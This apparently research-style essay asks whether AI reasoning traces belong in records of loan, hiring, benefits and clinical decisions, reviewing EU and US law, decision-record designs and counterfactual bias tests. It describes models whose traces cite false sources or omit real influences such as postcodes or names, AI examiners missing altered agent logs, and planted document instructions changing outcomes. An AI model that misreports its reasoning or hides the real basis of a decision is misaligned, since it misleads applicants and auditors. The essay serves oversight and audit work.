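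In the illustration, two traces reach the same score. One applies all eight rules correctly. The other confuses the patient's age with his weight and a blood test result, skips the rule for ages 65 to 74, infers hypertension from the blood test instead of reading it in the clinical note, and merges the rules for vascular disease and sex. By luck, these errors don't change his score. But a 70-year-old patient would lose a point because of the skipped rule, and a patient with hypertension and a normal blood test might lose one too. Anyone who checked only the final score would approve both models.

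The argument succeeds against keeping only the outcome. It is weaker against a record that has a row for each rule, showing the value used, its source and the points awarded.

| Error in the trace | What a reviewer would find in the rows |
|---|---|
| Confused age with weight and a blood test | A value in the age row that isn't 58 |
| Skipped the rule for ages 65 to 74 | An empty row |
| Inferred hypertension from a blood test | The blood test listed as the source, not the clinical note |
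| Merged vascular disease and sex | One entry where the form requires two |

All four errors would be visible if the rows accurately recorded what the model did. Software could prevent several of them by copying the age and sex from the patient's file and not calculating a score until every row was filled.

The source column is the weak point. A model filling it in might infer hypertension from the blood test but cite the clinical note. A doctor could still open the note, confirm the hypertension and rely on this patient's score. But the doctor wouldn't discover how the model had reached its answer, and the same method could harm the next patient. A trace has the same weakness, because the model could make the same inference and still write out a textbook account of all eight rules.

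A hospital could find the habit by running the case again, changing only the blood test result to normal. If the score fell from 2 to 1, the model must have been using the blood test. This works even if the trace doesn't mention the test, but someone has to think of changing that value, and a trace that does mention it could help them identify it. Huang and colleagues did not compare traces with separate rule checks, so we don't know how often each would catch such errors in practice.

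Recording a decision in separate rows makes sense only if the decision was made by applying separate rules. If a hiring model judges a career history as a whole, splitting that judgment into boxes might make the decision look more orderly than it was. The argument for consulting the reasoning trace is stronger for such decisions, even though the trace is no easier to verify.

### A clue is not proof

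Records of what a model did and wrote are often very good evidence. Dai and colleagues gave three AI examiners the log of a coding agent's work, including the agent's own words, and the examiners correctly identified the fault the agent had worked on in 74 to 91 per cent of runs. With only the finished code, they identified it in at most 17 per cent.

The same examiners overstated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Two of them noticed 49 per cent of altered logs. The third noticed 85 per cent, but also wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered ones.

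Some evidence may exist only in the reasoning trace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to log reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected, alongside inputs, tool calls and outcomes. A tool log doesn't record actions that were never taken, so if a loan model considered requesting another payslip but decided against it, the trace might be the only record of that decision.

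Suppose an auditor finds the line "this postcode has many defaults" in the trace of a refused application. That is a good reason to investigate, but the postcode may not have affected the decision. To prove that it did, the auditor would have to rerun the application with other postcodes, and the proof would be just as strong if the trace had never mentioned the postcode. If the trace mentions only income and debts, the auditor still has to run the same test before ruling the postcode out.

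## Do the laws on consequential decisions ask for a model's reasoning?

A statute may require a lender to keep or disclose a record even if that record is poor evidence. Laws on consequential decisions require three kinds of information: a log of events, such as when the system ran and which credit file it retrieved; a statement of reasons, such as debt payments above the lender's limit; and an explanation of the system's role, such as whether the model refused the application or only advised an underwriter.

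None of the provisions below mentions chain-of-thought, so whether a trace would satisfy them depends on more general wording.

| Law or guidance | Main demand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 | Logs of events, information for deployers | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the system's role and the decision | Start date open to argument |
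| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explanation of automated decisions | In force |
| US Regulation B | Specific reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| US securities record-keeping rules | Business records | In force |
| US bank model-risk guidance | Controls on models | Revised in April 2026, excludes generative AI |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Controls on models | Takes effect in May 2027 |

### Logs under the AI Act

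The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits and emergency triage. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The companies involved must be able to use the logs to identify risks and monitor how the system operates.

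Article 12 lists the required log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The list doesn't bind a lender, but it suggests that the events to be logged are facts about the system's use, which ordinary software can record. A trace on its own would therefore not satisfy Article 12, because it needn't contain the time, the input file or the reviewer's name. It would also include pages of text that the Article doesn't require anyone to log.

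Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, among other things. Traces might help a lender interpret individual outputs, but they wouldn't replace those instructions.

Retention is a harder question. Providers must keep their logs under Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and deployers must keep theirs under Article 26(6). Both must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 covers "the logs referred to in Article 12(1)", which are logs of events, but Article 26(6) lacks that cross-reference and covers whatever logs the system automatically generates.

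This difference matters for strict exclusion, under which nobody stores the trace. Suppose the lender runs an open-weight model, and its software writes every trace into the same file as the timestamps and database calls. A regulator could argue that the whole file is an automatically generated log, so deleting the traces after a week would break the law. The lender could reply that "logs" has the same meaning throughout the Act and that a trace is output, not an event. The lender's reading seems better, but the text doesn't settle the point. A lender that wants to discard traces would be safer keeping them out of the event log. With a hosted model, it's unclear whether a lender that holds an encrypted copy of the trace has control of it.

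The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lets the Commission's AI Office require a company to "retain all data and documents deemed to be necessary" for assessing compliance. The power covers only systems the AI Office supervises directly, mainly those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. An order could easily cover reasoning traces, but only those that still existed.

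The duties in Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 don't apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Omnibus moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply, so a benefits agency could run an old system for several years without the required logs.

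### An explanation of the system's role

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most Annex III systems. It applies when a decision based on a system's output legally affects a person, or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

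In the loan case, the lender might explain that the model calculated the debt ratio, that the result was above the limit, and that an underwriter confirmed the refusal. The trace would leave out the underwriter's confirmation, because the model generated the trace before the underwriter saw the case. It might also be too long and tangled to count as clear. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An applicant can dispute an income figure or produce another payslip, but can do much less with a trace showing that the model considered overtime and then dropped the question.

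The deployer may not have the facts it needs for such an explanation. Jankov and Piernot note in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the thresholds. These missing items all belong to the evidence state, and keeping the trace wouldn't reliably supply them.

Article 86 probably does not apply yet, though the point is arguable. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended provision on older systems also supports a later start, because it exempts operators of unchanged high-risk systems from the whole Regulation, not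 only Chapter III. A lender that refused a request today would still be relying on an inference.

There is also disagreement about what the Article adds, since it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, raised this problem before the Act's adoption but argued that the new right could still be useful. The right's clearest advantage is that it covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output, while the older right in data protection law centres on decisions a machine makes alone.

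### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts, a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough to show which of her data the assessment had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because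 neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how much a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

A raw trace has both weaknesses that this ruling identifies. It's a long account of intermediate steps, and it may not describe the procedure the model actually applied. The Court's suggestion closely resembles the rerun that would reveal a postcode's influence, and that rerun doesn't need the trace.

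The GDPR may still give applicants access to traces that a lender stores under moderate exclusion. Article 15 also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and a readable trace about an applicant will contain plenty of it, including the model's inferences about the applicant. Trade secrecy gives only limited protection, because the Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet* that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

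Courts are still working out when the duty to explain arises. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a refusal signed by a human can still fall under Article 22. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this case law to SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the bureau must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings, provided the score determined whether a business would deal with the person. The court sent four cases back to Dresden for judges to check this for each score. It also criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers.

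Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), says the rulings set a dangerous course for the future. Before the judgment, Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, had contrasted the German cases with three rulings in which the Court of Justice strengthened people's rights against credit bureaus.

These cases concern statistical scores, so they don't settle how a lender should explain a language model's decision. SCHUFA groups its data into types, such as past defaults and length of credit history, and can look up how its formula treats each one. A language model has no such formula for the lender to consult. It could generate a figure, such as income counting for 60 per cent of the decision, but the lender would have no reason to believe it without rerunning the application with other incomes.

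### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. Those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a standard quoted in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026). According to the regulation's official commentary, lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. One of the regulation's sample reasons, "excessive obligations in relation to income", would fit the loan example.

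A trace can be much longer than this duty requires and still fail to meet it by leaving out the real reason for the decision. If the underwriter's note decided the case and the trace discusses only debt payments, a notice based on that trace would be inaccurate, even if every figure in it were correct. Guda and colleagues describe a similar problem with instructions that an outsider plants in a document. If such an instruction changes the outcome without anyone noticing, the lender will send the applicant the wrong reasons.

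Regulation B therefore requires lenders to know why an application was refused, which is hard to find out when a language model made the decision. Copying the reasons from a trace is no defence if the trace is wrong, although traces disclosed more than final answers in Young's tests. A lender could avoid much of the difficulty by using the model only to read documents and having ordinary software apply the 43 per cent limit. It would then know which rule produced the refusal, and would only have to check that the model had read the figures correctly.

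Lenders must still give specific reasons for their decisions, even though the regulator's guidance has changed. In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders using AI not to pick reasons from the sample form unless they reflected the factors actually used. The Bureau withdrew the 2023 circular in May 2025, but circulars only interpret the regulation. Guda and colleagues note that the requirement itself comes from Regulation B and that the 2026 amendments left it in place.

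Regulation B also has a retention rule, which may be the most serious obstacle to strict exclusion in American lending. A lender must keep the application and any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating the application" for 25 months after telling a consumer the outcome. A trace is written, and an applicant's lawyer could argue that the model used it to evaluate the application, because later steps in the computation draw on the text of earlier ones. The lender could answer that the rule covers material such as payslips and credit reports, and that the trace is a by-product of the evaluation. The applicant's argument becomes much stronger if the underwriter read the trace before refusing the application.

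Guda and colleagues also describe a working system that checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The company had to show auditors, from a single case number, which factors had produced an outcome and whether the agent had applied the current policy. It found two failures that it had not expected from research focused on attacks. An outdated policy in the document store was causing needless checks on customers, and nobody could match the logs of the agent's tool calls to individual cases. Reasoning traces would have been a poor remedy for either failure, since a model can quote an outdated policy accurately.

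### Securities and bank supervision

Broker-dealers have their own record-keeping rules, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 and Rule 4511 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Rule 17a-4 requires them to preserve communications relating to their business, including internal memoranda, generally for three years. It is unclear whether a trace is a communication. The text a single model generates before its answer looks less like a memorandum than a message between AI agents does.

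FINRA's 2026 oversight report (published in December 2025) doesn't settle whether firms should keep a model's reasoning. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) notes that it was the first of these reports to discuss supervision, record-keeping and testing for AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. The report suggests that firms consider storing prompt and output logs, among other measures, but it creates no new legal duties. A firm could read "output" as the answer alone, although providers bill reasoning tokens as output too. Rhodes and Kang's proposal for meeting firms' existing duties records authorisations, inputs, software versions and effects, with no separate field for the model's reasoning.

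In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced the framework that banks had used since 2011. The version from the OCC (2026), the regulator of national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", along with software that only applies fixed rules. The loan example falls outside the guidance on both counts, because a language model reads the application and a simple rule sets the limit. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks still need their own controls for the excluded AI, and that the agencies plan to ask for information on the subject. For now, the guidance does not require reasoning traces or set a standard for judging them.

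Canada has taken a broader approach. In July, Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. Guideline E-23, from the federal banking and insurance supervisor, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models. Under the guideline, institutions should keep an inventory of their models and document, validate and monitor them throughout their use. Traces from individual decisions would not meet most of these expectations, because the guideline concerns how well a model works across many cases.

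Quebec's private-sector privacy law comes closer to requiring reasons. When a business makes a decision exclusively by automated means, the person affected can ask for the reasons and the principal factors that led to it. A trace may list plausible factors that did not lead to the decision, which is the same problem that arises under Regulation B.

### Grounds given at the time

Public bodies that decide on benefits or licences face a further rule. In the United States, courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had relied on principles from earlier court cases when it refused to let a company's managers convert shares they had bought during its reorganisation. The Supreme Court found that those cases didn't support the Commission's order. It would not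 uphold the order on other grounds, because the only ones that counted were "those upon which the record discloses that its action was based". The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result for new reasons, which the Court accepted in 1947.

The Court applied the rule again in 2020, in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California*. The department had ended a programme that protected from deportation people brought to the country as children, saying the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, a new secretary added policy reasons, which the Court refused to consider. As Brandes explains, an agency may elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones, partly because people challenging a decision shouldn't have to respond to reasons that keep changing.

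These cases don't bind private lenders, and state benefits agencies are mainly subject to other law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), however, the Supreme Court required officials ending welfare payments to state their reasons and indicate the evidence they relied on, but not to write a full legal opinion. EU institutions must clearly and unequivocally disclose "the reasoning followed by the institution". That wording comes closest to describing a model's reasoning trace, but it refers to the institution's own justification.

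One can reasonably argue that the rule favours keeping traces. A trace dates from the moment of decision, so nobody can have written it with a lawsuit in mind. An explanation the agency obtains from the model months later is the kind of account courts distrust, and Hao and colleagues' experiment suggests they would be right to distrust it.

But the rule concerns the grounds the agency chose to rely on, and storing a trace doesn't mean the agency has adopted its reasoning. A trace may raise a consideration and reject it, or raise one that the law forbids. If a benefits agency filed the whole trace as its reasons, a claimant could quote any line of it as a ground for the refusal. A short statement that an official approves on the day of the decision, with the evidence attached, fits the rule much better. Someone would still have to check the statement against the evidence, because even a statement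 approved that day could be wrong.

American courts are also reluctant to examine how an official reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning the Secretary of Agriculture about his thinking. The case offers only weak support for an agency that wants to withhold a model's trace, because the Court was protecting an official's independence, which a model doesn't have, and because the trace already exists in writing and can be read without questioning anyone.

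On English law, Brandes cites work by the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who suggests that officials may need a way to show that they didn't simply adopt an automated system's output. A trace ends before the official's part begins, so it can't show this, but the official's own note could, particularly if it identified something the official had checked or changed.

American courts review an agency's decision on the material that was before the agency at the time, so it is hard to defend excluding model reasoning that staff read before deciding. If a caseworker read a model's reasoning summary before stopping someone's benefits, the claimant can argue that the summary belongs in the record, whatever the agency's filing policy. The agency would have a stronger case for excluding the summary if it had shown the caseworker only the evidence and the proposed reasons.

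## What should a decision record contain instead?

A court can review an official's decision without knowing everything the official thought, provided the record shows enough. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, applied this idea to machine learning. They argued that explanations of a model often give regulators too little information, because a decision process begins before the model runs and continues afterwards. They proposed reviewability instead, which means breaking the process into parts and deciding what the organisation should record about each one. For the lender, those parts would run from choosing the model to investigating complaints.

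Cobbe and colleagues left the format of the records to later work. The record of a single decision has to include the outcome, the grounds for it, and the evidence state. The evidence state consists of the inputs and their sources, the rules, the versions of the model and policy, the actions the model took through other software, and what the human reviewer did.

Versions are easy to overlook until something goes wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. When the customer complains months later, investigators need to know which model version, prompt template and settings were in use, and who approved the model's release. In many organisations they would have to piece this together from configuration files, software logs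 and emails.

### Ten questions from four uses

Brandes bases the contents of a decision record on what its reader has to do. A reader with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the outcome, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. The record's statements about the decision must also be true. Brandes calls a record that meets both conditions sufficient, and derives ten questions from these four uses.

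| | Question | Uses that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What did someone claim or request, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 2 | Why was the matter in doubt? | Explain, limit |
| 3 | What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 4 | Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| 5 | Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 6 | What was the outcome, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four |
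| 7 | What does the outcome not establish? | Limit |
| 8 | What must stay true for it to hold? | Limit, challenge |
| 9 | Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | Re-derive |
| 10 | Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds? | Challenge |

Each question has to pass a removal test, in which Brandes leaves it blank in a record that answers the other nine and asks which use of the record fails. If the lender's record omitted question 7, for example, a reader could still explain, repeat and challenge the refusal. But another lender might read it as a finding that the applicant was likely to default, when the first lender found only that the debts exceeded a limit. The test gives a reason to include each question but doesn't prove that it's needed. Brandes wrote the questions with an existing format in view and hasn't tested whether people review decisions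 better with such records.

Question 2 also determines when a decision record is worth writing. Brandes reserves decision records for matters that cannot be settled by inspection or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. The loan example seems to qualify because of the overtime mentioned in the model's trace. It is unclear whether overtime counts as income, and the answer could change the result. Without that doubt, an ordinary event log would be enough, because anyone can divide 1,900 by 4,000.

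### A complete record can still be useless or false

Brandes separates four properties that people tend to confuse. Conformance is what software can check without understanding the decision, such as whether the required fields are present and agree with one another. Adequacy is whether the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. An appeal field containing "contact the relevant department" is filled in but gives an applicant little help. Record fidelity is whether the record is true of the decision. Merits are whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be wrong, in which case the record will help a reviewer find the mistake.

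To show how little conformance proves, Brandes made 164 variants of three invented records, with one defect in each variant. The basic structural check rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had a blank answer, a missing specialised field or two contradictory entries. Three further checks caught those. Since Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, these figures don't show how many errors the checks would catch in real records.

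The structural check accepted a record in which all 19 answer fields were empty. The format's five example records passed every check even though they gave the same boilerplate route of appeal for quite different decisions. Brandes also wrote a record that reported a split vote as unanimous, and it passed.

Another record truthfully described a mistake. The system had applied a rule about changes made after a clinical trial started to a change made before it started. This record also passed every check, but a reader could find the error by applying the stated rule to the listed dates. The lender's equivalent would be a record that listed debt payments of 41 per cent but gave the 43 per cent limit as the reason for refusing the loan.

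Brandes then tried the questions on a format that someone else had designed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content, and a public database collects these statements. The database's format fully covers four of the questions: what the material was, who made the decision, which rule they applied and what the outcome was. It partly covers what someone claimed and what the outcome doesn't establish. It has no fields for the remaining four, which are why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision and how to challenge it. The law requires platforms to tell the affected user about ways to challenge a restriction, but the public format leaves this out.

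In 25 statements from 25 platforms, free text addressed any of those four questions only twice. In 18 statements, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule, although the format has a field for that explanation. Under a stricter reading, the number was 24. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked. Still, a lender that only adds a compulsory "reasons" box can expect some entries like these.

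### ClinGuard and TRACE

Two other designs from 2026 focus more on AI systems that take actions. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) covers hospital coordination, such as arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility. A language model proposes each step, and separate software with fixed rules approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or refers it to a person.

In the worked example, the model proposes sending a referral without a required screening form. The record gives the timestamp of the patient data the model saw, with pointers to the original entries. It identifies the policy the proposal failed, the policy's version and the missing form, and includes an instruction for staff to obtain the form before trying again. A case manager's approval is still pending. The record also lists two facilities the system rejected, one because nobody had verified that it could provide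 the care and the other because it was outside the insurer's network.

Those short reason codes provide part of what people want from a trace, since they show why the hospital passed over the alternatives. An auditor can check whether a facility is in the network, but that wouldn't prove that the model rejected the facility for that reason.

Wu and colleagues tested the software on stored and synthetic patient records, not in live care. It caught 91.1 per cent of 1,000 planted faults in one set and 87.4 per cent of 500 in another, and its checks took less than 1 per cent of the processing time. No proposal in the tests reached approval, partly because the patient records lacked required forms. These results show how well the software stops faulty actions, but not whether a reviewer could use the decision records.

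*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record format for claims that an AI system is about to act on. The system must write a record with a verdict before it saves a memory or carries out a plan. The record states the claim and its type, the premises, the evidence and the warrants, which are the assumptions that connect the premises to the conclusion. It also lists any missing evidence and any defeaters, which are considerations that would undermine the claim. The verdict is to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim.

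Their illustration is the argument that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them do better in mathematics. TRACE splits this into three claims. It provisionally accepts the correlation if the data support it, defers the claim that lessons raise scores until there is better evidence of cause, and rejects the recommendation as stated. Set against Brandes's questions, the two designs cover different ground:

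| Question | ClinGuard | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim or request | Triggering event, proposed action | Claim and its type |
| 2. Source of doubt | Conflicts between plan and policy | Counter-arguments, defeaters |
| 3. Material | Patient data at a stated time, documents consulted | Evidence, credibility of its sources |
| 4. Decider | Software's verdict, required approvals | Left outside the record |
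| 5. Rule | Policies, versions and results | Warrants, policy version, failed checks |
| 6. Outcome | Verdict and progress of the action, but no duration | Verdict, but no duration |
| 7. What it doesn't establish | No field | No field |
| 8. Conditions | No dedicated field | Missing evidence; assumptions for causal claims |
| 9. Repeating it | Data pointers and versions | Recorded arguments and policy version |
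| 10. Challenge | No field | No field |

Neither design has a place for explaining how to appeal, which matters more to a refused applicant than to hospital staff or the software that reads a TRACE record.

TRACE still records reasoning, including premises, warrants and counter-arguments, so an objection to keeping any reasoning on file would apply to it too. But unlike a raw trace, a TRACE record sets out an argument for someone to assess. It also marks each part as stated, obtained by questioning the source, reconstructed by the assessor, absent or contradictory. In the loan case, a raw trace might contain "Overtime? Probably not, back to 47.5." The TRACE record would list the assumption that this overtime doesn't count, the policy behind it and the documents that could change the answer.

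If a language model reconstructs the missing assumption afterwards, a reader of the tidy record may mistake that assumption for the reason the first model acted on. Chang and Chang acknowledge that their checks only test whether the fields are consistent, so a writer who invents evidence could pass all of them. They illustrate their specification but leave testing its usefulness to future work.

### The loan record in full

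A record for the loan example needs a few more invented details. The applicant's payslips show basic pay of 4,000 a month and overtime of 450. The lender counts overtime only if six consecutive payslips show it, and the applicant has sent three. With the overtime, debt payments of 1,900 would be 42.7 per cent of income, just under the 43 per cent limit.

| Part of the record | Entry | Question |
|---|---|---|
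| Request | Applicant asked for a loan on 2 March 2026 | 1 |
| Point in doubt | Whether 450 a month in overtime counts as income | 2 |
| Income | Basic pay 4,000, overtime 450. Source: payslips for December to February, received 2 March, 10.14 | 3 |
| Debts | Monthly payments of 1,900. Source: credit bureau file, retrieved 2 March, 10.16 | 3 |
| Missing evidence | Payslips for September to November. Lender asked for them on 3 March and had none by 12 March | 3, 8 |
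| Versions | Model build 7, prompt 12, lending policy 3 | 5, 9 |
| Tools run | Document reader, credit bureau request, calculator. All returned results; log attached | 3, 9 |
| Rules | Refuse if debt payments exceed 43 per cent of income. Count overtime only if six consecutive payslips show it | 5 |
| Calculation | 1,900 / 4,000 = 47.5 per cent | 5, 9 |
| Model's output | Recommended refusal, 12 March, 9.02 | 3 |
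| Human review | Underwriter opened the payslips and credit file, confirmed both amounts, checked for new payslips and adopted the recommendation unchanged, 12 March, 15.40 | 4 |
| Outcome | Refusal of this application. Applicant may apply again | 6 |
| Limits | Does not establish that the applicant is likely to default or that the overtime is irregular | 7 |
| Conditions | Both amounts are correct, policy 3 applies and no further payslips arrive | 8 |
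| Repeating the decision | Anyone can redo the calculation and apply the rules. A new run of the model may differ, and nobody can rerun the underwriter's judgement | 9 |
| Reasons sent | "Your debt payments are 47.5 per cent of your income and our limit is 43. We could not count your overtime because we have three of the six payslips we need." | 5 |
| Appeal | Within 30 days, send the missing payslips or dispute either amount. A different underwriter will decide | 10 |

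The record lists the model's recommendation as one item of evidence and identifies who adopted it in a separate entry. Brandes's format requires this separation wherever a model contributes to a decision. The review entry also has to include what the underwriter did. Akhtar and Freeman (2026) point out in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* that a one-click approval records that someone approved, but not what they checked. In their design for classifying industrial data, a reviewer can accept, reject, modify or add individual arguments, and the system stores every change.

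The record addresses all ten questions. The applicant learns from it that three payslips might reverse the refusal, which the figure of 47.5 per cent alone would not have shown. An auditor can redo the division and check the overtime rule against the policy. A reviewer might ask whether nine days was long enough to wait for old payslips.

The entries aren't proof that the underwriter opened the payslips, so an auditor who doubts it needs other evidence. The record also doesn't show whether 43 per cent is a sensible limit or whether the overtime rule is unfair to people in new jobs. Those questions concern the lender's policy, and answering them takes data on many loans. The record doesn't show why the model recommended refusal either.

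### Was the stated ground the real one?

A critic could accept every line of the record and still object that it shows only that the lender could justify the refusal. The model may have recommended refusal because of the applicant's postcode, and the debt ratio happened to provide a respectable reason. The objection is serious, and Brandes's definition doesn't avoid it, because a record has fidelity only if the rule it cites is the one the decider applied.

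The record describes the decision truthfully if the underwriter did compare the debts with the limit, whatever produced the model's recommendation. If the underwriter approves everything the model recommends, the stated ground may be false, but the record would be the same. Having ordinary software apply the limit would reduce the problem, but where the model itself weighs the application, the lender has to run experiments.

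The basic experiment is to rerun the decision with one input changed and everything else, including the model version and prompt, kept the same. Since answers vary from run to run, the lender should run both the original and the changed application many times and compare the refusal rates. The record needs the complete inputs and the exact model and prompt versions because otherwise a change in the result might come from a new prompt instead of the new postcode.

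The loan case contains a trap for anyone who tries this. The application is over the limit, so a model that follows the rule will refuse it with any postcode. Suppose the lender also tests a version with debt payments of 1,520, or 38 per cent of income, and runs each combination 100 times. The results, again invented, might be:

| | Applicant's postcode | Another postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Payments at 47.5 per cent of income | 100 refusals | 100 refusals |
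| Payments at 38 per cent of income | 30 refusals | 4 refusals |

At 38 per cent, changing only the postcode reduces refusals from 30 to 4. A lender that tested only the original application would wrongly conclude that the postcode had no effect. The applicant's refusal still stands under the policy, but other people from the same area are probably being refused loans they qualify for.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes tests that changed one attribute at a time in loan, hiring and university admissions cases to find influences that models' reasoning left out. In the hiring cases, five models showed unmentioned biases associated with Black-sounding names. The hiring effects were 3 to 5 per cent, smaller than the 6 to 12 per cent Karvonen and Marks found on the same data. About a third of all the biases detected had confidence intervals that included zero, so some of them may be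 due to chance.

The search was automatic, and it also found an effect of Spanish-language ability that the earlier, manual study had not identified. This partly answers the objection that such tests find only what someone thought to look for. A trace could still suggest a factor that neither a person nor an automatic search had tested.

Effects of this size are hard to see in one applicant's file. Suppose a lender refuses about half of its applicants and the postcode shifts that rate by 4 percentage points. The lender would need roughly 2,450 separate applications with each postcode to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing each application with both postcodes can lower that number, but a few reruns of one complainant's file could easily miss a bias that affects hundreds of people. The lender therefore needs tests across many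 applications, and each decision record should cite the results for the model version used in that decision. It's safest to run the tests before deployment, because the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time someone complains.

The same method can show which piece of evidence a decision depended on. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an emergency-care system that makes decisions without generating text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every option, such as ordering a scan or choosing a diagnosis, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. The system logs the question, the patient information it used, the probabilities and the rule.

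Decision2Care diagnosed 546 past emergency admissions with 86.5 per cent accuracy, in a median of 2.2 seconds each. Three versions of a language-model agent that writes out its reasoning scored between 86.1 and 91.7 per cent and took more than 90 seconds per case. Decision2Care is fast enough to make reruns practical. Bao and colleagues removed the results for two pancreatic enzymes from the 37 pancreatitis cases that had them, and accuracy fell by 54.1 percentage points. Removing any other single source from those cases changed nothing.

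They also examined the four admissions in which the system was confident and wrong, and traced each error to one imaging report. Without that report, the system reached the correct diagnosis in three of the four. In the fourth, it had never ordered the enzyme tests. Adding an enzyme result from the patient's file didn't correct the diagnosis, but it lowered the system's confidence enough to send the case to a clinician. None of these findings required a written account of the system's reasoning.

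Rerunning a model with one detail changed can miss that detail's influence, because other details may carry the same information. If an applicant's postcode is changed, for example, the name of a local employer can still indicate where they live. Some altered files also describe unlikely people, such as an applicant with a surgeon's salary and a trainee's job title, and a model's response to those may be poor evidence of how it treats ordinary applicants.

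Akhtar and Freeman's design might suit hiring decisions, which may involve no calculation to repeat. In disputed cases, several AI agents submit arguments for and against each option, with citations and numerical scores, and a formula combines the scores to select a winner. A reviewer can strike out a weak argument and see how the result changes, and an auditor can later recompute the outcome without running a model. An employer could list arguments about a candidate's experience in the same way.

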